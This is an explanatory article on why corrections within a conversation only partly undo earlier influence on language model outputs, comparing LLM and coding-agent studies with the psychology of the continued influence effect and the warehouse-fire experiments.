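# Why in-context corrections fail to undo earlier influence on language model behaviour

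## What it means for a correction to fail

In the psychology of memory and reasoning, the continued influence effect is the finding that people keep using information after it has been retracted, even though they noticed the retraction. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Participants read a news report that blames the shutdown of a waterworks on a company that dumped toxic chemicals. A later passage clears the company, but readers still tend to agree that the company should answer for the incident.

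Users of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often correct what they said earlier. They fix a mistyped date, change a requirement, or drop an idea they had suggested. Whether the earlier content then stops affecting the output has to be tested. The question has become more pressing as people give longer tasks to AI agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a code editor) and steer them by typing corrections along the way.

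### Turns, context and weights

A language model takes a text and computes a continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. What it produces depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed, and on its context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. In a conversation the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, write the history that the model has before it at turn k as

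H_k = (u_1, a_1, …, u_{k−1}, a_{k−1}, u_k)

where each u is a user message and each a is a reply. The new reply a_k depends on the whole of H_k, and at the next turn a_k joins the history too.

A correction in a chat adds an instruction to disregard earlier text, but it doesn't delete that text or change the model's weights. A new conversation therefore starts without the correction. Within the same conversation, after a user writes "Make it 2 bags, not 4", the earlier sentence about 4 bags is still in the context. The model's attention mechanism, which lets each new word draw on the words before it, can still draw on that sentence.

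Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, a study of coding agents, trace the difficulty to a mismatch: a conversation only ever grows, while the specification it describes keeps changing. They write the set of requirements in force after turn t as

M_t = (M_{t−1} \ D_t) ∪ A_t

that is, the previous set, minus the requirements D_t that the turn cancels, plus the requirements A_t that it brings in. The set can shrink, but the text cannot, unless the software around the model edits it. And the model ordinarily has no separate copy of the set to consult, so each reply depends on inferring afresh, from the text, which parts still hold. Treating everything in the conversation as binding gives the wrong program. So does obeying only the last message, because that message seldom repeats the older requirements that still stand.

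### Four kinds of correction

From here on, "correction" means any later message that says earlier content is wrong, withdrawn, replaced or not to be used. The experiments on models involve four kinds.

- A retraction withdraws content and puts nothing in its place: "Ignore what I said about a budget limit."
- A replacement swaps an old value for a new one. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, give the example of a user who asks for a restaurant in New York and then changes the place to Brooklyn.
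- The rejection of a proposal leaves things as they were: "Would 2 bags be enough? No, stay with 4."
- The clarification of an ambiguous request settles which reading the user meant. In an example from Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, a user wants a memo polished for "tomorrow's review", and the review turns out to be an engineering postmortem and not a board meeting.

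Different kinds of correction require the model to discard different things. After a replacement, it should discard an old value that was once correct. A rejected proposal was never in force, so any effect it has on the final answer is harder to excuse. After a clarification, nothing the user said was false, but the model should discard an earlier reading that its first draft may already reflect. In the memo example, the second draft adds root causes and mitigation steps but keeps the smooth tone of a board presentation. Lin and colleagues call such traces contamination.

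An addition ("I'm also vegan") is not a correction, because everything said earlier still applies. Some experiments include both. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), for example, simulated users interrupt a web-browsing agent halfway through a task to add, revise or retract something.

### How much of the influence survives

To judge that a correction has failed, we need to know what the output would have been without the withdrawn content and what it would have been without the correction. Psychologists have a standard design that provides both comparisons. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, describe it using a common story about a warehouse fire. An early message suggests that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders contributed to the fire, and a later one says that the closet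 where they were supposedly kept was empty. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and coders count the answers that blame the paint or the cylinders.

The full design has three conditions. People in condition B, the baseline, never read the false cause. People in condition U read it and get no correction. People in condition C read it and then read the correction. Comparing C with U shows whether the correction did anything, and comparing C with B shows whether it did enough. If the three letters also stand for the average scores in the three conditions, the share of the influence that survives the correction is

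R = (C − B) / (U − B)

As an invented example, suppose the average participant blames the false cause B = 0.2 times when it was never mentioned, U = 3.0 times when it was mentioned but not corrected, and C = 1.6 times when it was corrected. Mentioning the false cause raised the average by U − B = 2.8, and C − B = 1.4 of that increase remains after the correction, so R = 1.4/2.8 = 0.5.

R is 0 when the correction has undone all of the influence and 1 when it has undone none of it. A value above 1 means that the correction backfired, leaving answers further from the baseline than the false information alone did. A value below 0 means that it overshot, so that people avoid the false cause more than those who never heard of it. Counts of mentions leave hardly any room for overshooting (in the invented example, even zero mentions would give only −0.07), whereas ratings on a scale leave plenty.

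Estimates of R from real data can be imprecise. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* reports an experiment in which participants saw misinformation about COVID-19 and had their attitudes measured either before or after a standard debriefing. A third group saw only harmless content. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher than in the third group before the debriefing and 8.4 points higher after it, so R is about 0.59. But the 5.9-point difference between the two exposed groups has a standard error of 3.6 points and is not statistically significant, so the data are also consistent with a debriefing that had no effect.

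R is a ratio of two differences, so it is unstable when U is close to B and undefined when they are equal. It is also calculated from averages, so R = 0.5 could mean either that everyone half gave up the false cause or that half the people gave it up and the other half kept it.

Averages can also hide failures in individual cases. In a study by Wu and colleagues, coding agents met the final specification in 78.8% of runs when the user stated it once, and in 78.7% on average when they reached the same specification by four other routes, including replacement and retraction. Yet of 100 matched sets in which the direct run succeeded, 35 contained a failure on at least one other route. Some of these failures must be due to chance, since two runs of the same agent on the same text can differ. The route with the most failures (19) only repeated the requirements, without correcting anything. The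 result is therefore a good reason to examine matched cases, but only weak evidence that withdrawn content caused the failures.

Most experiments on models leave out condition U. They compare a conversation that contains a correction with a clean condition, in which the model gets only the final, correct information. This comparison measures the remaining loss, C − B, but not the share of the earlier influence that the correction undid. A loss of eight points could be the remnant of a very large influence, which would mean the correction mostly worked, or the whole of a small one, which would mean it did nothing.

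Zou and colleagues have the reverse gap. They compare C with U, using a baseline agent that never receives the user's update but is scored against the updated goal. In the revision tasks, these uncorrected agents almost never succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.5 passed a 50% success rate within about 15 actions of the update, so the corrections clearly had a large effect. The comparison doesn't measure how much more an agent would have achieved with the right goal from the start.

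It is not obvious what U should be for a rejected proposal. If a user suggests 2 bags and never decides, the task itself is unclear.

### What counts as an effect like the human one

A poor answer after a correction can have many causes, and three tests help narrow them down. First, the withdrawn content must have changed the output when left uncorrected. Second, the correction must have registered. Third, the corrected output must still differ from the output for a prompt of matched length that never contained the withdrawn content.

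Experimenters can easily assume that the initial influence had an effect. When the debriefing researchers ran a second study, on elections, the misinformation had no reliable effect in the full sample, so finding C equal to B would not have shown that the debriefing worked. The same problem partly affects the retraction tasks of Zou and colleagues, where agents that were never told of the retraction still did comparatively well.

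Registration is harder to establish than it sounds. Connor Desai and Reimers asked participants directly about the message that carried the correction, and only a little over half reported it, against 95% in an earlier laboratory study with the same story. They suspect that the question was unclear and that people had in fact retained the correction. With models the nearest equivalent is acknowledgement, a statement in the output that the correction has arrived. In coding tasks Lin and colleagues found an acknowledgement in 93.5% of cases and an actual revision in 86.4%. In writing tasks the order was reversed, with 84.0% acknowledging and 94.3% revising. So a model can change course without mentioning it, and mention it without fully changing course. (The tested models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the grading, which calls for some caution about differences of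 this size.)

Matched length matters because adding a correction makes a conversation longer, and models do worse in longer conversations even when nothing is withdrawn. Chen and colleagues measured this on 414 tasks with eight models. When the user proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy was 8.06 percentage points lower than in the same conversation without the proposal. When the user instead used two messages for neutral clarifications, accuracy fell by 4.43 points. Only the remaining 3.63 points can be attributed to the rejected proposal. For accepted changes, the corresponding remainder was 1.12 points.

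A clean condition that puts the whole task into one message is an even worse comparison, because spreading an unchanged task over several messages lowered scores by 36.30 points in the same experiment. Tack and colleagues report that GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% on single-message mathematics problems to 80.5% in conversations where the user's wishes evolved. Those conversations mixed replacements with gradual disclosure and changes of task, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of superseded values. When they varied each kind of change separately, accuracy declined with more of any of them. Psychologists also control for length. *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation* uses control reports that have neutral text where the others have the retraction.

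Matching length is not enough, because the wording of a correction can have its own effects. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied models that grade texts, using something close to the full design. On one summarization task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 4.245 out of 5. When the prompt also contained a low score from a supposed earlier evaluation, the average fell to 3.817. With an added instruction to disregard earlier scores, it was 4.043. The formula gives R = 0.47 for these three averages, as if the instruction had removed about half of the influence.

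That figure is wrong, because the instruction also raised the scores of texts with no earlier score, from 4.245 to 4.500. Measured against the correct baseline of 4.500, the gap is 0.457, slightly more than the 0.429 without the instruction, and R is about 1.07. The instruction did not help, but the uncertainty intervals of the two gaps overlap, so it did not demonstrably make things worse.

The same instruction worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into categories with a wrong label in view. The label lowered accuracy by 7.76 points without the instruction and by 0.00 points with it, which gives an R of zero, although the interval around the 0.00 runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of nearly 5. However, in both results the instruction was in the same prompt as the misleading score or label, whereas an ordinary correction would come in a later message.

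Connor Desai and Reimers found a related problem in people. Participants who read only the correction blamed the paint and gas cylinders about as often as those who had also read the original claim. A correction that names what it withdraws also introduces it, so a run with no mention of the content and a run with only the correction are both reasonable baselines. Comparison with the no-mention run shows the combined effect of the claim and its correction, while comparison with the correction-only run shows what the original claim added.

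### Two failures that look the same

An output that fits the old content does not by itself show continued influence, because the correction may have dropped out of what the model works from. Such forgetting happens, for instance, when software shortens a long conversation to a summary (known as compaction) that leaves the correction out. Lin and colleagues distinguish forgetting, where the relevant evidence is missing from the effective context, from the failure they study, where the evidence is present but the old reading still shapes the answer. Their test conversations are short and the clarifications explicit, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the contamination they found.

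A correction can also appear to fail because the model never received one that applied. The user may have made it in a different conversation, which has no effect because the weights have not changed, or worded it so that it did not cover the content at issue. For example, "Make the report shorter" does not withdraw the wrong sales figure in the report's second paragraph. Such cases belong to condition U, and counting them under C makes corrections look weaker than they are.

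With models, a fairly direct way to tell the three apart is to copy the conversation at the point where the faulty output appeared and ask the model, in the copy, which requirement now holds. If it gives the old requirement, the correction was lost, was never there or did not register, and reading the context will usually show which. If it gives the new requirement even though the output followed the old one, forgetting is a poor explanation. Even then, the correct answer shows only that the correction was available, not that it had any effect on the faulty output.

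## How retracted information keeps influencing people

The warehouse-fire story comes from A. L. Wilkes and M. Leatherbarrow (1988). According to *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992), readers who had learned that the closet was empty still drew on the paint and gas cylinders more often than people who had never been told about them. This happened whether the correction repeated the claim or only referred to it indirectly.

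### The warehouse fire

The psychologists Johnson and Seifert turned the story into an experiment that many later researchers adapted. In their 1992 version, 64 students read a booklet of 13 short messages at their own pace, without turning back. Two of the three groups read in message 5 that the closet held oil paint and gas cylinders. One group read the correction immediately, in message 6, and the other only in message 12. The control group read in message 5 that the closet was empty, and no later message corrected this.

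The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions tested recall of facts from the messages, and another ten required an inference, such as where the toxic fumes came from or why an insurer might refuse to pay. Two final questions checked whether the students had noticed a correction. A coder who did not know each student's group counted the answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas.

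The control group averaged 1.3 such answers, since people can suspect carelessness without any hint. The delayed-correction group averaged 3.5 and the immediate-correction group 4.0. Everyone in the delayed group and 90.9% of the immediate group recalled the correction, and the pattern stayed the same when Johnson and Seifert excluded participants who did not recall it.

The immediate correction tested whether the false claim keeps its influence because people draw conclusions from it while they still believe it, and later fail to find and revise those conclusions. Students who read the correction on the next page had little time to draw any, yet they did no better than the others. So at least some of the influence probably arises after the correction, when people return to the withdrawn claim to make sense of new facts or answer a question.

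This experiment had no group that read the false claim without a correction, but Johnson and Seifert (1993) included one in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*. Among 61 students, those who read about the closet without a correction made an average of 3.88 inferences that fitted the paint and gas. Those who also read the correction made 3.40, and the difference was not significant. A third group, who read that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders, made only 1.13 such inferences, although 80% of them could say what the shop sold. This suggests that the inferences depended on the materials being in a place where they could explain the fire, since merely mentioning them was not enough.

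In the same experiment, a single direct question about the cause would have missed most of the influence. Only 13.1% of all the students named the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible for the fire, even though one of the three groups had no reason to doubt that these were in the closet. But 64.5% referred to the paint and gas at least once as if they had been there.

Johnson and Seifert (1994) named the continued influence effect in an article reporting five experiments. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, report an effect size of d = 1.52 for the first of these. The measure d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online with a French translation of the story and 44 participants.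 For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers. Those who had read the false claim and its correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers based on the false cause, paint and gas, compared with 15.8 in the control group. An even split would have given 15, so the control group hardly favoured the false cause.

The replication found an effect (d = 0.69), but it was less than half the size of the original. The estimate is also imprecise because there were so few participants, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29. The change from open questions to fixed answers may explain some of the drop.

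### The size of the average effect

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, differ widely on how much influence remains. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones, Hall Jamieson and Albarracín, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants, measuring differences between groups as d. People who read only the misinformation differed from people who never read it by 2.41 to 3.08. People who also read a correction differed from those who read only the misinformation by 1.14 to 1.33. They still differed from people who never read the misinformation by 0.75 to 1.06, which is the continued influence effect.

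The estimated share of the influence that survived depends on how we combine these figures. It is about a third if we divide the remaining effect by the initial one, but somewhat more than half if we subtract the effect of the correction from the initial effect. The two methods disagree because not every sample contributed to every comparison. The second estimate is close to the rule of thumb that *Some misinformation is more easily countered* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) reports from the literature, which is that a correction typically halves people's reliance on the false claim.

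In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small effect after it was corrected (r = –.05, or a d of about 0.1). The minus sign means that the corrections did not fully remove the misinformation's influence. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = .045).

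Both teams measured what is left after a correction, so their results probably differ because they pooled different studies. An initial effect of more than two standard deviations is plausible for an invented story, because hardly anyone mentions gas cylinders without having read about them. On a real topic people already have opinions, so a single false message moves them less, and less can remain after the correction. An average near zero can also hide large differences between studies, because those in which people overreact to a correction cancel out those in which they underreact.

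A third meta-analysis, *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), supports the idea that results differ between invented and real topics, although it measured how far corrections lowered belief, not how much belief remained. The average effect across 65 results was r = .35 (d of about 0.75). It was .48 for misinformation that researchers had made up and .14 for misinformation already in circulation. Corrections also lowered belief less in politics (.15) than in health (.27).

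Researchers still disagree about what such averages mean. According to the review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a more recent meta-analysis of misinformation about science found no significant average effect of corrections. Butler and colleagues objected that such corrections do work. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) say they combined studies of belief updating, belief perseverance, debunking, correction and continued influence. These types of study use different materials and comparisons, so the average depends heavily on how many of each are included. An experiment with similar material is a better guide to what a particular correction will do than any of these averages.

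### What makes a retraction work better

The remedy with the best-known support is to give people another cause for the event. In their second experiment of 1993, Johnson and Seifert had 81 students read a longer version of the fire story. One group read only that the closet had been empty. Another group read this and then read that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances, which pointed to arson. A comparison group read the evidence of arson but never read about paint or gas.

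In *The Implications of Corrections*, Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) tested 116 students to see how the wording of the denial matters. The plain denial was that the closet had been empty. A stronger one added that nobody had ever stored paint or gas anywhere on the premises. Two others explained how the mistake had happened, either because a truckers' strike had stopped an expected delivery or because the cans in the closet had really held coffee and soda.

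The table gives the average number of inferences consistent with the paint and gas. The last column gives R, the share of the influence that remained, calculated from these averages.

| Experiment | Correction | Never read the claim | Read it uncorrected | Read it corrected | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Seifert | Plain denial | 2.10 | 4.32 | 4.14 | 0.92 |
| Johnson and Seifert | Denial plus evidence of arson | 2.10 | 4.32 | 2.60 | 0.23 |
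| Bush and colleagues | Plain denial | 0.70 | 4.05 | 2.16 | 0.44 |
| Bush and colleagues | Stronger denial | 0.70 | 4.05 | 3.16 | 0.73 |
| Bush and colleagues | Denial explained by the strike | 0.70 | 4.05 | 1.74 | 0.31 |
| Bush and colleagues | Denial explained by the coffee cans | 0.70 | 4.05 | 1.85 | 0.34 |

The plain denial left 92% of the influence in the first experiment and 44% in the other, although both used the same basic story and students from the same university. Part of the difference could come from the baseline group in the first experiment, which had read about arson when the plain-denial group had not. But the denial in that experiment barely reduced the influence, so the share would be close to 100% with any reasonable baseline. Chance is a more likely reason, since each group had only about 20 people, and all the shares in the table are therefore rough estimates.

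The evidence of arson brought the inferences most of the way down, but people still mentioned the paint and gas. Johnson and Seifert also counted every reference to these materials that a student did not mark as mistaken. The average was 3.25 in the group given the alternative cause and 3.71 in the group given the plain denial, against 0.29 in the group that never read the claim. Some of these references come from the free recall test, which asked students to reproduce the reports, so they need not mean that anyone still relied on the claim.

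Later results for alternative causes are mixed. When Connor Desai and Reimers ran the fire story online with 78 people, corrections with and without the arson evidence both reduced references to the paint and gas. The Bayes factor comparing the two corrections was 0.36, meaning the data fitted "no difference" about three times as well as a difference, which is weak evidence either way. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) note that an alternative cause did not help at all in some studies, and that a believable alternative is often unavailable outside the laboratory.

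The stronger denial did no better than the plain one and may have done worse, though the difference was not significant (p = .10). Bush and colleagues suggest that people read extra insistence as a sign of doubt. In research that Buczel and colleagues review, several retractions worked better than one when people had met the false claim several times, but not when they had met it once.

The evidence for explaining the mistake is weaker than it first appears. The two explained denials did significantly better than the two unexplained ones combined, but much of that difference arose because the stronger denial did poorly. Compared with the plain denial alone, they lowered the count by only about 0.4, which is less than the standard error of the difference (roughly 0.5, if the groups were equal in size). When Bush and colleagues counted only answers without a hedge such as "if there was paint",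 the explained groups no longer differed significantly from students who had never read the claim. But their averages were still about twice as high (1.21 and 1.40 against 0.65), so this is not good evidence that explanations removed the effect.

More recent reviews still favour detailed corrections. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* concludes that refutations, which explain why a claim was wrong, work better than bare retractions, and that longer refutations work better than short ones. In the 2017 meta-analysis, however, more detailed corrections were associated with both larger correction effects and more remaining influence from the misinformation. These findings are compatible, because researchers may have written more detailed corrections in studies where the misinformation had a strong effect to begin with. In such studies,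 a correction has more to undo and can also leave more behind.

The source and timing of a correction also matter. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and worse when that source was credible, when people had met the claim repeatedly or when time had passed before the correction. The effect of delay seems to conflict with the 1992 fire experiment, where a delay made no difference, but that delay lasted only a few pages of reading.

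Warnings can also come before the misinformation. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that a specific warning, which described the continued influence effect in detail, made people rely less on retracted information but did not eliminate the effect. Buczel and colleagues consider a warning combined with an alternative cause the most effective technique, but even the combination left some influence. In Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis, warnings in advance had less than half the effect of rebuttals afterwards (r = .16 against .38). Warnings in advance are also hard to use, because one has to know that a falsehood is coming.

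Inoculation warns people and also shows them a weakened form of a misleading argument with its refutation, so that they have counterarguments ready. In an experiment by Buczel and colleagues, participants read several invented news stories, and half of the participants were inoculated first. The retractions came from sources that were expert, trustworthy or both. Without inoculation, the source made no difference. Inoculated participants relied less on the misinformation only when the retraction came from a source that was both expert and trustworthy.

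Connor Desai and Reimers report that corrections that explicitly repeat the misinformation reduce its influence more than corrections that don't. Researchers had long worried about repeating a false claim while correcting it, because repetition makes a claim familiar and familiar claims seem truer.

None of these techniques has reliably removed the effect. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* likewise concludes that debunking in general reduces false beliefs but does not eliminate them.

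The worry about reminders was part of a larger worry that corrections might backfire, leaving people more convinced of a false claim than if it had gone uncorrected. A 2020 review by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer found that researchers had widely failed to reproduce such effects, even under conditions that should have favoured them. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers who first proposed the idea, wrote in 2021 that political misperceptions probably persist for other reasons. Most researchers now regard backfire effects as rare or doubtful. The stronger denial in the fire experiment didn't backfire either, because people who read it made fewer inferences from the paint and gas than people who read no correction (3.16 against 4.05), though it may have worked less well than a plain denial.

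### Where the effect is weak or missing

Many studies have used the warehouse fire story, so some findings may depend on it. Connor Desai and Reimers tested this by writing a second story with the same structure, in which a van crashes and an early report blames a drunk driver. They randomly assigned 115 people to one of the two stories, with or without a correction. The false report either stated the cause or only implied it.

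In the fire story, a correction clearly reduced references to the false cause when the report had stated it, but not significantly when the report had only implied it. Another team had earlier found the same pattern in a story about stolen jewellery. In the crash story, the correction worked well whether the false cause was stated or implied. The study had no group that never read the false cause, so it can't show that the influence vanished, and one of its eight groups had only 11 members. Still, the crash result is a reason not to assume that the pattern in the fire story holds for every story.

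Results on how people judge other people are even less consistent. In one earlier study, people read that a student had slapped his girlfriend, and their impression of him recovered fully after the claim was retracted. In another, people continued to judge a patient more negatively after a psychiatric diagnosis was withdrawn. *Did he or didn't he* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reviews these studies and reports three new experiments.

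Mickelberg and colleagues had participants read 27 statements about a man named John, most of them trivial. In the first experiment, one statement said that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. Six statements later, some participants read a line labelled "RETRACTION" saying that he had not. The researchers added a detail that fitted the accusation, a visit to a marriage therapist, because earlier work suggested that false information is hardest to give up when it ties in with other facts. They asked for judgments only at the end because repeated ratings in their previous studies might have drawn too much attention to the retraction. Even so, only one of the three experiments, each with a different accusation, showed continued influence. In the other two, participants fully discounted the accusation.

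Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found a much steadier effect. In two online experiments, with 437 and 517 people in the main analyses, participants read invented social media posts about fictional candidates. Some candidates were accused of misconduct in one post and the accusation was refuted in a second, some were accused with no refutation, and some were never accused. Right after reading, participants rated candidates whose accusation had been refuted lower than candidates who were never accused (d = 0.56 and 0.50). After 20 to 30 minutes the difference had fallen to 0.27 in both experiments, and in the second it was unchanged two days later. Participants were also less likely to pick the wrongly accused candidates in a mock vote.

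Forgetting the refutation does not explain this result. When Cohen and colleagues kept only the cases in which participants later recognized which posts they had seen, the immediate effect was still 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.41 in the second. The effect was stronger among younger people and those who said they relied on intuition, while political orientation made no difference.

It is not clear why withdrawn accusations hurt candidates more than they hurt John, though part of the reason may be statistical. Cohen and colleagues compared each participant's ratings of different candidates, which removes much of the noise, whereas the first John experiment compared separate groups of about 100 people. A comparison between groups of that size can easily miss an effect like the 0.27 that remained after half an hour. For the same reason, these values of d are not directly comparable with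 those from the fire experiments. The retractions also differed. The line about John came from the experimenters with an official label, while the refutation of an accusation was just another post, which readers could accept or ignore.

### Jurors and debriefed participants

When a judge rules evidence inadmissible after the jury has heard it, the judge tells the jurors to ignore it. Steblay and colleagues (2006) pooled 48 studies, with 8,474 participants, on whether jurors comply. Despite the instruction, the inadmissible evidence still shifted verdicts in the direction it pointed. Jurors seemed to comply better when the judge explained the ruling.

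Unlike the paint in the closet, excluded evidence may well be true, since judges often exclude it because of how the police obtained it. A juror who keeps using a secretly recorded confession breaks a rule but isn't necessarily wrong about what happened. Jurors may therefore keep using such evidence as much because they want to reach the right verdict as because they can't put it aside.

Psychologists noticed a related problem in their own experiments. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and falsely told some that they had got 24 of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. The experimenters then revealed that they had fixed the scores in advance. *Suppression of Misinformation in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) reports that people kept rating their true ability in line with the feedback. In a second experiment, observers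 who had watched the task and heard the debriefing also kept their impression of the student's ability.

Ross and colleagues also tried a longer debriefing that explained how first impressions can persist after the evidence for them is gone. This generally removed the students' false beliefs about themselves. It worked better than the advance warnings in the news-story experiments, perhaps because it came after the false feedback and addressed the specific impression the students had just formed.

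## Why retractions fail in people

Forgetting the correction explains little of the continued influence effect. In one of Johnson and Seifert's warehouse-fire experiments, nearly everyone who read the correction could recall it, but they still relied on the retracted claim about paint and gas. Psychologists have proposed two explanations that involve memory in subtler ways, and a third in which people remember the retraction but don't fully believe it.

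### Retrieval, updating and distrust

According to the retrieval account, a reader of the fire story keeps two separate memories, one of the paint and gas and one of the empty closet. When someone later asks where the toxic fumes came from, the paint comes to mind automatically, because it is a familiar part of the story and an obvious source of fumes. Recalling the empty closet takes a deliberate search. If the reader doesn't make one, or if the search fails, the reader answers that the fumes came from the paint. A direct question about corrections prompts the search, which would explain how the same person can report the retraction on one page of a questionnaire and ignore it on another.

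If this is right, the false claim should influence people more when it is more familiar, and less when something helps them recall the retraction as they answer.

In the model-updating account, the failure happens earlier, while people are still reading. Readers build a situation model, a mental picture of the event that combines the text with their own knowledge and inferences. Once the paint and gas are in this picture as the cause of the fire, readers connect them with the fumes and the explosions. After the retraction, they have to remove the cause and rework whatever depended on it. But removing it leaves the fire unexplained, and people may prefer a complete but wrong picture to an incomplete one. Or they may start the revision and never finish it, because it takes effort.

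On this account, people's answers should depend on the picture of the event they have right after reading the retraction. A cause central to the event should be hard to remove from that picture, and a replacement cause should make it easier. Information that arrives later should make little difference.

On the distrust account, readers remember the retraction and consider it, but only half believe it. Some doubt is understandable, because in many of these stories a source reports one thing and later the opposite, without explaining the mistake. If this account is right, the influence should weaken when the retraction comes from a trusted source or explains the error well. People who keep using the claim should also say, if asked, that they doubt the retraction.

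Many of the older findings fit more than one account. In the 1993 fire experiment, for example, evidence of arson made people rely less on the paint and gas to explain the fire. The arson evidence fills the gap in the situation model, but it also gives people a competing answer to retrieve and makes the retraction easier to believe.

### Measuring the picture people form

Hey and colleagues knew of no earlier continued-influence experiment that had measured situation models, so they designed one. They had 435 people in Britain read the story about the waterworks and the dumped chemicals. One reporter accused the company and another retracted the accusation. Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger who had spread false information before. Half the participants learned about each reporter before reading that reporter's statement. The others learned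 about each reporter only after reading the statement and answering questions about the event.

Those nine questions, most of them open-ended, measured the situation model. They covered topics such as the health risk of the water and the likely legal consequences. Participants answered them once after the accusation and again after the retraction, and independent raters scored how far the open answers agreed with the accusation. After the second round, participants spent 45 minutes on arithmetic and other tasks, including reading *The Great Gatsby*, before rating six statements that fitted the accusation.

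The two memory accounts predict different results because of when people learned how reliable each reporter was. Everyone already knew this by the final test, so the reporters' records should affect everyone's judgments if people rely on what they can retrieve at the test. But if people rely on an impression they formed while reading, the records should affect only the judgments of those who knew them while reading.

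The records influenced only participants who knew them at the time. For these participants, an accusation from the journalist instead of the blogger raised later agreement by about 0.7 standard deviations, and a retraction from the journalist lowered it by about 0.6. For those who learned the records late, both differences were about 0.1 or less and not statistically significant. In the whole sample, agreement with the accusation right after the retraction correlated at 0.57 with agreement at the final test.

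These results favour the updating account, but some details don't fit it. Among people who knew the records early, the accuser's credibility affected final judgments entirely through the situation models that Hey and colleagues measured. Only about a quarter of the effect of the retracting reporter's credibility came through the updated model. The rest may have come from a separate memory of how credible that reporter was, which is closer to retrieval or distrust than to updating.

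In the same group, people's impressions before the retraction predicted their final judgments about as strongly as their impressions after it. The old impression seems to have survived alongside the new one, much as the retrieval account predicts. Neither pattern appeared among people who learned the records late, and it is unclear why.

The experiment also doesn't show that people in the late group still remembered the reporters' records at the test. When they rated each reporter's credibility, they could see the descriptions again. If they had forgotten the records, the retrieval account would also predict no effect, although Hey and colleagues think such forgetting is unlikely. Since everyone read both the accusation and the retraction, the results show what changes people's agreement, but not how much of the accusation's influence remained.

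### Results that fit updating less well

If a false claim keeps influencing people after a correction because they fail to update their picture of the event, making that update harder should increase the claim's influence. Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, tried to make it harder by having people change rooms between the claim and its correction. Earlier research had found that people divide experience into separate events, and that walking through a doorway makes things from the previous room harder to remember, so changing rooms should make people less likely to connect the claim with its correction.

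In the first experiment, students read a news report that gave a false cause for an event, then a correction that gave a different cause. One report blamed an emergency landing on bad weather, and its correction blamed a mechanical failure. Reliance on the false cause, on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged 3.57 among students who changed rooms before the correction and 4.00 among those who stayed. It averaged 6.50 in a separate online group that read no correction. The data were about three times as likely if changing rooms made no difference as if it did.

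In the second experiment, participants played detectives in virtual reality at the scene of a burglary, where a betting slip cast suspicion on the homeowner's son. Emails later established that he had been out of town. People who read the emails at the crime scene had an average reliance score of 4.24, while those who read them after moving to a police station averaged 3.43. The move therefore reduced reliance on the clue, whereas the updating account predicts an increase. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the change of scene separated the clue and the retraction in memory, so people could retrieve the retraction with less interference.

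However, this is weak evidence for the retrieval account. The data supported a difference between the groups only about twice as strongly as no difference, and about one in five people in each group chose to charge the son. The design also unintentionally had people who stayed at the crime scene change location twice between the retraction and the questions, while those who had already moved changed only once. The retraction may therefore have been easier to recall for those who had already moved. This would still be a retrieval effect, but it leaves open whether the change of scene ever interfered with updating.

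Brain imaging hasn't settled whether retractions fail when people read them or when they later retrieve the information. Sanderson and colleagues describe two studies by Gordon and colleagues. In the 2017 study, brain areas involved in combining information showed distinctive activity while people read retractions, but not when they later answered questions. The 2019 follow-up found no difference during reading and suggested that the failure occurs at retrieval.

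Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eyes of 74 students as they read 12 news stories, each in two parts. In six stories, the second part left the original cause unchanged. In three, it gave a new cause without mentioning the old one. In the other three, it gave a new cause, but also reminded readers of the old one and said that the authorities had ruled it out.

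Students spent longer on the second part when it contained a correction, even after allowing for the extra text, and less time on the surrounding details, so they evidently noticed the change and worked on it. Their reliance on the old cause, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with one, and 0.49 with a correction and a reminder.

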